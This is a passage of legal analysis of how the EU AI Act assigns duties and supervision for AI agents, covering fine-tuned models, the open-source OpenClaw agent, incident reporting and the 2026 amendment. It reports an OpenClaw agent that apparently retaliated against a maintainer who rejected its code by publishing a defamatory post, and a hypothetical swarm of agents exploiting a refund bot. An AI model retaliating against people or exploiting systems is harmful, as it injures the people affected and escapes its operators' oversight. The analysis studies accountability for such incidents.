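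A's own duties cover part of the gap. One reason the guidelines give for the threshold is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that A should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. If A runs the fine-tuning service, it can screen B's examples and test the resulting model. If anyone can download the weights, A can test before release how easily its safeguards can be removed, but it can't stop people from removing them afterward.

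The one-third threshold in the guidelines is only indicative, so a change that used little compute but significantly increased systemic risk could, in principle, still make B a provider. But according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed a third. A company that had relied on that sentence would have a good argument against a fine. The Commission could keep the threshold for ordinary fine-tuning and list a few changes that make a company a provider however little compute they use, starting with the deliberate removal of safeguards.

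### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third mark. At least one agent company seems to have passed it within a year. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a model made for its coding agent. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor did not mention this at first, and its co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss".

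In a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model came from the base. The rest came from Cursor's own training, so Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third mark. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same version of Kimi. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of that model's total computation at 85%, so Cursor would have used about 17 times the one-third mark.

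These public figures are rough, and Robinson's may include work that the Commission would exclude, such as failed experiments. But such work would have to make up almost 90% of Cursor's share to bring Composer 2 down to the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it is probably the provider of a modified general-purpose model.

Cursor seems to have only a weak argument that its coding model is not general-purpose. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, but a coding agent also has to follow written instructions, plan its work and explain what it did. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Cursor used a training platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI. Cursor would still be the provider, because it sells the model under its own name.

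Cursor would then have to publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that data as undisclosed for Composer 2.5.

Whether Composer 2 has systemic risk is harder to tell, because Robinson gave a ratio but no total. The computation used to train the original model counts towards the modified model's total, so Composer 2 would pass 10^25 operations if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so by the rough formula it would reach that number with around 13 trillion tokens of training data. If it was trained on more than that, Cursor would have had to notify the Commission.

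Cursor now belongs to SpaceX and calls its product Grok Build. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The one-third test would no longer matter for an agent built on that model.

### A developer that fine-tunes its own model

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that the test does not apply to a developer's own model. The Commission treats everything A does to its model after the large pre-training run starts, before or after release, as part of the life of the same model. A's duties for the model therefore continue no matter how much A fine-tunes it.

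Suppose A and B each fine-tune A's model with 10^23 operations, on similar data, for identical recruitment agents. A must keep its technical documentation up to date and cover the new version in its assessment of systemic risks. B has no such duties for its version, even if the two models behave the same way. If each used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, both would have duties for their own versions, although B would have to document only its own changes.

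A can also benefit from this rule. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The European Commission confirms in its help-desk answers that this extra time may also apply to a new release if the same provider developed it from the same pre-training run. A could therefore fine-tune an older model, sell it under a new name and keep the later deadline. Endal and colleagues consider it unclear how the deadline applies to a customer that substantially modifies the same older model.

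## OpenClaw: an open-source agent that runs on other companies' models

OpenClaw is free software that people install on their own computers, whereas in the cases so far a company sold the agent under its own name. Users give it tasks through chat apps such as Telegram or Signal, and it can read their e-mail, manage their calendars and run commands. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. By the summer of 2026, people were setting up 4.5 million new agents a week, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation that now maintains it.

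OpenClaw contains no language model. The user connects one in a setup wizard, either with a subscription or access key from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or by running an open model on their own hardware. The model then decides what to do, and the software carries it out. Users can switch models at any time. They can also add "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, and edit a text file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's personality.

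Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation, an American non-profit with paid staff, releases the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it.

That same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent's blog then carried a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and described the project as a "social experiment".

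### Who is the provider?

The foundation is the obvious candidate for provider, since it develops OpenClaw and releases it under its own name. But it could argue that it does not supply an AI system, because the Act requires such a system to infer outputs from its input, and OpenClaw cannot do so until the user connects a model. This argument is rather formal, since the software has little use without a model, but the Commission has not clearly ruled it out.

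The foundation could also argue that it does not put anything on the market, because Article 3(10) covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". inno³'s *Open Source and AI* points out that free supply can still be commercial. The foundation has corporate donors and works with more than 30 organisations, some of which sell products based on its code. As long as it sells neither software nor services itself, it probably has the better argument, but a court could disagree.

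Even then, the foundation might be putting OpenClaw into service. Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, and does not mention commercial activity. The foundation may therefore become a provider when a company downloads OpenClaw for its staff. This route does not apply when a private person downloads it for personal errands, because that person is not a deployer.

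The user is a weaker candidate for provider. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that built a customised agent on OpenClaw for its employees, under its own name, could well be the provider. But MJ Rathbun's operator chose the name, the models and at least part of the personality file, which looks more like configuring someone else's software than developing a system, though the Act draws no clear line between the two.

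The companies whose models the agent used are providers of those models. They did not develop the agent or put their names on it, so they are not its providers.

The provider is much easier to identify when a company sells a product based on the code. Microsoft is the provider of Scout, its workplace agent that uses OpenClaw technology, whatever the foundation's legal position. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's Nemotron models. If Nvidia supplies that package commercially in the EU, it is probably the provider of both the agent and the models.

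### The exemption for free and open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

The third exception removes most of the exemption's benefit for agents. OpenClaw chats with people and writes text, so it falls under Article 50. If the foundation is a provider, it must design the agent to disclose that it is AI and ensure that its text is marked, even though it gives the software away. An agent that only sorted files on a server might qualify for the exemption, but if it was not high-risk, the exemption would relieve its provider of little more than the duty to support AI literacy among its staff.

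Compliance would be difficult for the foundation. It could make disclosure the default, but users can delete any notice because they have the code. It also cannot watermark the text, since another company usually runs the model.

The high-risk exception depends on how someone uses the software. An employer that set up OpenClaw to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to comply with Chapter III despite the open-source licence.

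Monetisation may also affect whether the exemption applies, although Article 2(12) does not mention it. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) reads the exemption as covering only products that nobody monetises. Recital 103 supports this reading, since it excludes components from the Act's open-source exceptions if they are offered for a price or monetised through services such as technical support. Selling support would weaken both the foundation's claim to the exemption and its argument that it is not engaged in commercial activity.

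Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists separate open-source provisions for components, in Article 25(4), and for models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). An open licence for the agent does not change the model's status. When a user connects OpenClaw to Claude, Claude is still a closed model, and Anthropic keeps all its duties for it.

### Personal use

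Most people who run OpenClaw at home have no duties as deployers. Article 3(4) leaves personal, non-professional use out of the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion for people whose activity is "purely" personal. A freelancer who has the agent look for clients is a deployer. It is less clear whether someone who uses one agent for both family appointments and invoices is a deployer, but the word "purely" suggests that the professional use counts.

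Neither provision exempts providers. A hobbyist who publishes an agent for others can still be a provider if they meet the rest of the definition.

MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. That sounds like a hobby, but nobody can check while the operator remains anonymous. A professional operator would have had few extra duties. The Act does not require the deployer of an ordinary coding agent to supervise it, so a deployer could lawfully tell it, as this operator did, "you respond, dont ask me". Since August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which might cover a post like MJ Rathbun's. The operator may also be liable under other laws, such as those on defamation.

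### Does the link to OpenAI change the answer?

OpenAI has considerable influence over OpenClaw. It is a major donor to the foundation, provides computing power to run models, and has set up an internal team called Claw Labs, which Steinberger leads. The foundation also said in its announcement that he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". In a post about his move to OpenAI, Steinberger wrote that the company had made strong commitments to let him spend time on the project.

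Even so, OpenAI is probably not the provider. It arguably has the software developed, since it pays the lead developer, but it does not release OpenClaw under its own name or trademark. The foundation does, and it is a separate organisation. If OpenAI controlled the foundation so closely that the two formed a single undertaking, this could affect which authority supervises the agent but would not by itself make OpenAI the provider.

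When a user chooses Claude or DeepSeek, OpenAI has no duties under the Act for that model, even if an OpenAI employee wrote the software that uses it.

OpenAI must take OpenClaw into account when it tests its models under the Code of Practice, because it could hardly claim not to know that OpenClaw uses them. The same is true of Anthropic, whose trademark complaint led the project to drop the name Clawdbot. If OpenAI's staff use OpenClaw at work with a GPT model that is on the market, OpenAI is also a deployer of the agent and must monitor the model as part of that agent.

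### Who has to report serious incidents?

The Act has two reporting duties, one for providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and one for providers of models with systemic risk (Article 55(1)(c)). Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code gives signatories specific deadlines. The table compares Article 73, as worded in Osborne Clarke's consolidated version, with the Code.

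| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) and Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Harms covered | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, expressly including mental health, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
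| Causal link | The system led to the harm directly or indirectly, or there is a reasonable likelihood that it did | The model's involvement led to the harm directly or indirectly, or the developer reasonably suspects that it did |
| When the time limit starts | When the provider or deployer learns of the incident | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
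| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for "widespread infringements". All these limits are maximums, and a provider must report sooner if it has established a likely link. It can send an incomplete report and add the details later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

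Signatories of the Code must send updates on an incident every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that they must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

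Both duties allow for uncertainty about the cause. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reasonably suspects its model disrupted critical infrastructure and has to report this before it has proof. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report under Article 73 as an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

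Article 73 will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply. The European Commission invited comments on draft guidance until November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

### Did anyone have to report the attack on Shambaugh?

Article 73 did not apply because the high-risk rules were not yet in force in February 2026. An agent for fixing scientific software would not have been high-risk anyway.

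Article 55 had applied since August 2025, so any developer whose model had systemic risk and was involved in the incident may have had a duty under it. The main obstacle is the type of harm, because the listed harms do not include damage to someone's reputation. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* alleges defamation and harassment but does not describe serious harm to health or property.

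The best argument for a report would rely on fundamental rights. Defamation law is largely national, so breaching it would not normally breach Union law. Publishing false statements about a named person could breach EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but it is uncertain whether that law covered an anonymous operator in an unknown country.

Even if the harm qualified, the developer would have to know or reasonably suspect that its model was involved. The operator switched between several models from several companies, and Shambaugh reports that no single company had complete information. A developer that read about the case could have searched its logs for the text of the post, if it still had them. The Code does not specify how likely a model's involvement must be when any of several models could have written the text.

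The Act probably did not require anyone to report the incident. It is listed in the AI Incident Database, a voluntary public collection, where developers could find it. That may help them improve their models, but it gives the AI Office nothing beyond what is already public.

The result would be different for more serious harm, such as an OpenClaw agent irreversibly damaging the control system of a regional water supply. A signatory would have to report within two days of learning that its model was involved. Neither the foundation nor the agent's user would have to report under Article 73, unless one of them was the provider of a high-risk system. If the user told nobody which model the agent had used, the signatory might never learn that its model was involved, and the two-day period would not begin.

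### Why the cause is hard to assign

At least four things may have contributed to the attack on Shambaugh. A model wrote the text instead of refusing. OpenClaw let the agent work for days without approval. A command-line tool for GitHub, which hosts Matplotlib's code, let the agent publish posts and comments. The agent's personality file contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a programming "God".

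It is unclear who wrote that file. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instructions, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, supported by detailed evidence such as a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity and differences in style between the agent's posts and the operator's.

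Gardhouse and Oueslati describe the agent as having gone "rogue", which is the most likely explanation but not an established fact. The right fix depends on whether the agent acted alone. If it did, a developer could train its model to be less likely to retaliate, and the foundation could require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person. If the operator ordered the attack, this would be a case of misuse, and an approval step would not have prevented it.

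A good investigation would run the same file and task with each model and check which ones produced an attack. It would need the original settings and logs, which were on the operator's virtual machine. The public has only the operator's account of them and the agent's visible activity on GitHub. A report under the Code must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, and a model developer could not complete either properly from its own records. The developer would not have to find a single cause for a reporting duty to apply, though, because indirect involvement is enough.

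### Agents from different providers

Assigning a cause is even harder when several agents contribute. Suppose a customer's OpenClaw agent discovers that B's refund agent pays out after the fifth complaint. The OpenClaw agent posts the trick on Moltbook, and thousands of other agents, running on different models, copy it. The shop loses a large sum in one night, although each agent did roughly what its user or provider intended.

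None of these agents is high-risk, so Article 73 does not apply. Each model developer might have to report the incident if the loss counted as serious harm to property, but it would see only its own model's requests. The shop would probably understand the pattern first, but it has no duty to report it.

Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft AI, examines this problem in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Quebec research institute Mila. The brief cites an experiment in which researchers combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The brief treats this as a failure of interaction, but the original study's title refers to adversaries who misuse combinations of safe models, so the result is better evidence about deliberate misuse than about agents that interact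 by chance.

The brief cites a more directly relevant 2025 study on attributing failures, in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in only 53.5% of failed tasks and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases. They had complete logs, which no single company would have after an incident like the refund one.

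Nugteren proposes several remedies:

- agents should carry verifiable identifiers and keep logs from which investigators can reconstruct an interaction;
- providers should test how their agents behave with other agents, including under competitive pressure;
- the AI Office should develop procedures for joint investigations by several providers;
- users, researchers and civil society groups should be able to notify authorities of suspected incidents.

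Identifiers would help with commercial agents, but an OpenClaw user could remove their agent's identifier. They would work better if sites such as GitHub refused unidentified agents, and the foundation has set up a council on agent identity that could help develop a common format. An identifier might still not reveal who operates the agent, in which case it might not have helped Shambaugh, who already knew that MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent.

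Letting outsiders report harm seems the most useful proposal for this case, because the victim noticed the harm before any company did. Article 85 already lets people complain about suspected infringements of the Act, but there may be no infringement in either the attack on Shambaugh or the refund example.

The brief also asks the Commission to consider adding agents above a certain level of autonomy to the high-risk list, which would extend Article 73 to many more agents. This would help less with OpenClaw, because somebody would still have to be its provider, and a volunteer project might struggle to meet the requirements of Chapter III. Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "many hands problem" and argue that disclosure duties do not solve it when responsibility itself is fragmented.

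### If a model developer sold the same agent

Suppose Company A sells a personal agent with the same features as OpenClaw. The agent runs on A's servers and uses A's model, which has systemic risk.

| | OpenClaw running on A's model | A's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the agent | Possibly the foundation, possibly no one | A |
| AI notices and marking | The foundation, if it is the provider | A |
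| Monitoring under the Code | A chooses how to monitor its model | A monitors the model as part of the agent |
| Records of what happened | Mostly on the user's computer | Mostly on A's servers |
| Report under Article 73 | No one, unless the agent is high-risk | No one, unless the agent is high-risk |
| Report under Article 55 | A, if the harm is serious and A learns that its model was involved | A, if the harm is serious |

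A private user would have no deployer duties in either case. If A's agent published the same attack on a volunteer, A would probably not have to report it either, because the harm would be the same. But A would know which model wrote the text, could check whether the user asked for it, and could stop the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent run for six more days after the attack.

If serious harm occurred, A could not argue that it did not know its model was involved, since it would have the records and could start investigating the cause at once. If A also sold the agent for a high-risk use, it could have to report the same incident both as the provider of the agent and as the provider of the model. Under the 2026 amendment, both reports would normally go to the AI Office.

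## The 2026 amendment: which authority supervises which agent

Which authority supervises an agent depends on whether the company that built it also made its model, although the Act's transparency rules and high-risk requirements are the same in both cases. Under Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises an agent if the same provider, or the same corporate group, developed both the agent and the model inside it. If company B builds an agent on company A's model, national authorities still supervise it unless another rule applies. The European Commission's *Article 75*, a help-desk page with the text in force since 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the amendment changed.

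### From the 2024 Act to the final text

Article 75 of the 2024 Act already gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system whose provider had also developed its model. According to Recital 161 of that version, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 161*, the aim was to avoid overlapping competences, and national authorities were responsible in "all other cases". But Article 75 did not describe the AI Office's role as exclusive or list any exceptions. It also did not mention corporate groups, so a developer could have argued that national authorities should supervise an agent sold by its sister company.

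In November 2025, the Commission proposed to make the AI Office solely responsible for these systems and to add AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines to its remit. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the proposal as further centralising enforcement.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects governments' reactions to a draft from February 2026. In that draft, the rule also covered providers within the same "undertaking", but national authorities would supervise AI in products under EU safety laws and AI in critical infrastructure. Several governments wanted more exceptions. Germany asked for one covering finance. Austria wanted national authorities to keep supervising AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, and to keep enforcing the prohibitions in Article 5.

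Lawmakers accepted part of this. The final text adds exceptions for justice, for financial institutions, and for police and border authorities, but none for elections or the prohibitions. It also sets out the AI Office's powers in new Articles 75a to 75d, whereas the Commission had wanted to define them later in an implementing act.

### Which of A's agents stay with national authorities?

Article 75(1)(a) has four exceptions. Even if one company made both the model and the system, national authorities supervise:

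- AI systems related to products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure;
- systems whose provider is a law enforcement body, a border authority or a financial institution, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- the systems in point 8 of Annex III that concern the administration of justice.

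When A makes both parts, the AI Office supervises every other use in Annex III, including biometrics, education, recruitment, access to public benefits and influencing elections.

The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions depends on who provides the system. If a bank trains its own general-purpose model and builds a credit-scoring agent on it, the national financial supervisor is responsible for that agent. If A sells the bank a similar agent, the AI Office supervises A, because A is the provider and is not a financial institution. The financial supervisor still supervises the bank as the deployer. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the exception as covering systems that these bodies "use", which is broader than the law. The summary also leaves out critical infrastructure.

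The reference to Article 74(6) is badly placed, because that paragraph concerns only financial services. Read literally, the reference would cancel the exception for police and border authorities, whose systems can never fall under Article 74(6). The sensible reading applies the reference only to financial institutions.

The word "undertaking" may cause more disputes. Czechia and Italy complained in February that its meaning was unclear, and Italy suggested "group" instead. The final text keeps the word without defining it. In EU competition law, it covers companies that act as a single economic unit, normally a parent and the subsidiaries it controls. If the courts use the same meaning here, a minority investment will usually not be enough to make two companies one undertaking. National authorities would then supervise Amazon's Kiro whenever it runs on Claude, despite Amazon's stake in Anthropic,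 while the AI Office supervises Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Very large platforms and search engines

Under Article 75(1)(b), the AI Office supervises any AI system that is, or is integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, if they reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU. The AI Office supervises these systems regardless of who made the model, and the four exceptions do not apply.

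This can bring a customer's agent under the AI Office. If a marketplace of this size builds B's refund agent into its site, the AI Office supervises B, even though the model is A's. The marketplace is a deployer from outside B's group, so a national authority supervises its duties under the AI Act. This is odd, because recital 32 of the amendment justifies central supervision by the platforms' reach and their potential to cause large harms. In practice, the marketplace still has some central supervision, since the Commission supervises it under the Digital Services Act. The recital treats the risk assessments and audits under that law as the starting point for examining AI on such platforms.

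### Deployers, incident reports and the sandbox

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the agent's provider or belongs to the provider's group. If A's staff use A's recruitment agent to hire people, the AI Office supervises both the agent and its use. If an employer in Finland buys the agent, the AI Office supervises A and a Finnish authority supervises the employer. Unfairly rejecting one applicant could then lead to two investigations, one into how A built the agent and one into how the employer used it.

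For B's agent, the Finnish authority could investigate both companies. It could order B to correct the agent within at most 15 working days, and ban the agent from the Finnish market if B did nothing. Under Article 79, other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other member states must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

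The same authority cannot take these steps against A, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. The AI Office must reply within four months, stating that it intends to act or explaining why it will not. This procedure lets national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative, as Slovakia had requested. Article 75a also allows a request on weaker grounds, but sets no deadline for replying to one.

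Reports of serious incidents follow the same division once the high-risk rules apply. B must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. A must report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the country where A or its representative is based. If A's representative is in Ireland and the harm occurs in Finland, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Finnish one. Portugal had asked how the new reporting route would work when an incident required action in a particular country. The general duty to cooperate may fill this gap.

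The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies develop and test AI systems under supervision before release. It is open only to systems under Article 75(1), with priority for small and mid-sized companies. Most start-ups won't qualify, because they build on another company's model, so they will have to use the national sandboxes, which member states must have running by 2 August 2027.

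### Grok Build: one tool with several possible supervisors

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, Gizmodo reported. SpaceXAI develops the Grok models. SpaceX then bought Cursor, whose coding tool is now called Grok Build. SpaceXAI had previously used that name for a separate agent that runs in a terminal, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

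A change of ownership can change which authority supervises an agent, even if the software stays the same. The AI Office supervises Grok Build when it runs a Grok model, because companies in the same group developed both. Before the purchase, national authorities would have supervised the same combination. Cursor had helped to train Grok 4.5, but the model's provider, SpaceXAI, was a separate company.

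All this applies only to what SpaceX offers in the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 was not yet available there when it launched in July.

When Grok Build runs Claude, national authorities supervise the agent because SpaceX made it and Anthropic made the model. The AI Office still supervises Claude as a model. The same would be true of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave notice that the company would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expected developers to keep some access by entering their own OpenAI keys, which changes who pays for the model but not who developed it.

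The tool's Composer models are a less obvious case. They build on Moonshot's Kimi, but Cursor is probably their provider. If so, the AI Office would supervise an agent running on Composer, and would have done so even without SpaceX. By the same logic, a customer that fine-tunes a model beyond the one-third threshold takes on duties for the model and also gets a new supervisor for its agent.

Users can switch between these models, and a tool may itself choose a different one for each step of a task. Article 75 does not deal with this. There are at least two ways to read it:

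| Reading | Grok Build with a Grok model | Grok Build with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination of tool and model is a separate system | AI Office | National authorities |
| The tool is one system, and one in-house model is enough | AI Office | AI Office |

The first reading follows the wording more closely, because the article's test is who developed the model on which the system is based. But it works badly for features that all the models share. If the notice that users are dealing with AI is too small, an authority in France and the AI Office could reach different decisions about the same line of text. The second reading avoids this, but it would let a company move its whole product under the AI Office's supervision by adding one small model of its own. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, SpaceX has to expect questions from both the AI Office and national authorities.

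SpaceXAI also owns X, a very large online platform, so the AI Office supervises the Grok chatbot inside X under the platform rule too. That rule would cover Grok Build if the tool were integrated into X, even if it ran on Claude, but common ownership alone is not enough.

### Powers and fines

The table compares the two recruitment agents under the amended Act, using Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

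| | A's agent | B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the provider | AI Office | National authorities |
| Access to documentation and data sets, and to source code if necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | The same |
| Maximum fine for breaching the high-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same |
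| Fine for breaching a duty that Article 99(4) does not list, such as AI literacy | Up to €15 million or 3% | Depends on national law |
| Daily penalties for not cooperating or complying | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | Depends on national law |
| Commitments that the supervisor can make binding | Yes, under Article 75b | No such procedure in the Act |

The main fines are the same, but Article 75c lets the AI Office fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. If A and B both ignored their duty to support AI literacy, A could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, while B's penalty would depend on the country. A daily penalty of 5% of average daily turnover would be about €1.4 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

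During an inspection, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. The Office can also order a company to keep data. Czechia wanted all market surveillance authorities to have this power, but Austria thought they already had it under the general EU regulation on market surveillance.

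The AI Office must send A preliminary findings before deciding that A has broken the rules, and must give it access to the case file. A can offer commitments to end the case. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Who has the staff?

The amendment requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, and recital 29 mentions a "sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. The requirement is hard to enforce because neither it nor the recital sets a figure or changes the EU's budget procedure.

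National authorities may be no better prepared. The amendment's recitals cite delays in setting up national governance as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Germany accepted that central supervision could relieve national authorities of some work.

But the AI Office can also ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf, and can appoint their investigators to its own teams if they agree. Sweden warned that such requests might be extensive and wanted authorities to be able to refuse them under defined conditions, but Article 75 does not give them that right. A shortage of experts in the member states could therefore slow investigations of A's agent as well as B's.

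After a successful case, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its work on the breach from the company responsible, but this does not pay for the staff who have to find the breach.

### When an investigation of B's agent leads to A's model

A national authority may be unable to explain a failure in B's agent without information about A's model. If the agent is high-risk and the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get the information, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant. For other agents, the authority can still ask the Commission to use its powers over models, but this deadline doesn't apply.

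The authority must also involve the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose system breaks the rules and deployers can use that system directly for a high-risk purpose. For example, if B sold a general office agent that could rank job applicants, and the authority suspected that it broke the rules, the authority would have to evaluate the agent with the AI Office.

As a downstream provider, B can itself complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) if it thinks A has broken the Act, for example by refusing to provide the documentation required by Article 53. B must name a contact at A, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks A infringed them. The AI Office could then demand the documents and, if they were not enough, evaluate the model. The Act sets no deadline for dealing with the complaint, and B may hesitate to accuse a company whose model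 it needs every day.

The amendment also introduced fines for breaching Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to agree in writing on the help that a high-risk provider needs. B could report a refusal to its national authority under the general right to complain in Article 85, but it is unclear how an authority would decide which company was to blame for a failed negotiation.

The employer cannot use Article 89(2), because it is not a downstream provider. It can complain to a market surveillance authority, as can a rejected applicant.

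### Should the model's developer determine the supervisor?

Recital 31 justifies the central role by coherence, clarity and effectiveness, and by the reach of the systems concerned. The coherence argument is convincing for an agent like Claude Code, because the AI Office already supervises the model and can trace a dangerous action from the agent's tools to the model's training without asking another authority for the file. It could also notice if A gave its own agent team safety information that it withheld from B. A company with one product for the whole EU also does not have to explain it to 27 countries.

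In the Council's collection, Germany objected that supervision would depend on who developed the model rather than on the risk of the system. It called this arbitrary and warned of fragmented oversight. The two recruitment agents support this objection, because both can harm the same applicants in the same way, yet an authority that wants to compare them now has to work with another authority. Germany supported central supervision of systems from developers of models with systemic risk, except for regulated products. The final rule also covers a small company that has trained a modest general-purpose model and sells a recruitment agent built on it, although neither the model nor the agent may be widely used.

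Estonia doubted that giving the AI Office exclusive competence respected subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do so well enough themselves. It wanted to limit the AI Office to cross-border cases. This would have left purely local problems to national authorities, but software on sale in one member state is usually on sale in others, so the limit might have excluded few agents. Ireland first wanted to see whether the similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. For platforms, it suggested that the AI Office should act only if the authority in the company's home country had not acted.

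Austria also objected that the AI Office is part of the Commission and so is not independent of political functions. The exceptions for police, border authorities and courts only partly meet this concern, because the AI Office still supervises A if A, rather than a police force, provides a system for law enforcement. Austria also argued that a general-purpose system could not be high-risk, because a high-risk system needs a specific purpose. This does not fit Article 75, which refers to any system based on a general-purpose model. The exceptions for high-risk uses would make little sense if no such system could be high-risk.

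Spain feared a conflict of interest if the Commission both assessed systems before release and supervised them afterwards. The February draft allowed the Commission to entrust those assessments to independent testing bodies, and the final text requires it to do so. The Commission remains responsible for the result. Recruitment agents do not need such an assessment.

The case for supervision by the AI Office is strongest where the agent's risks come from the capabilities of an advanced model. It is weaker for recruitment, where the supervisor needs to know how employers select people and what counts as discrimination in the country concerned. A rule based on systemic risk, as Germany suggested, would have reflected this difference more closely, but it would have been harder to apply because a model can pass the threshold or lose the classification while the agent stays on sale.

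### Does a different supervisor mean a different obligation?

Which authority supervises an agent mostly does not change what the law requires of its provider. Article 75 determines who enforces a duty, while other articles set the duty itself. A and B must meet the same standards of accuracy, oversight and transparency for identical agents, and a rejected applicant has the same right to an explanation in both cases. However, A must send its incident reports to a different authority than B does, and it risks fines that B may not face.

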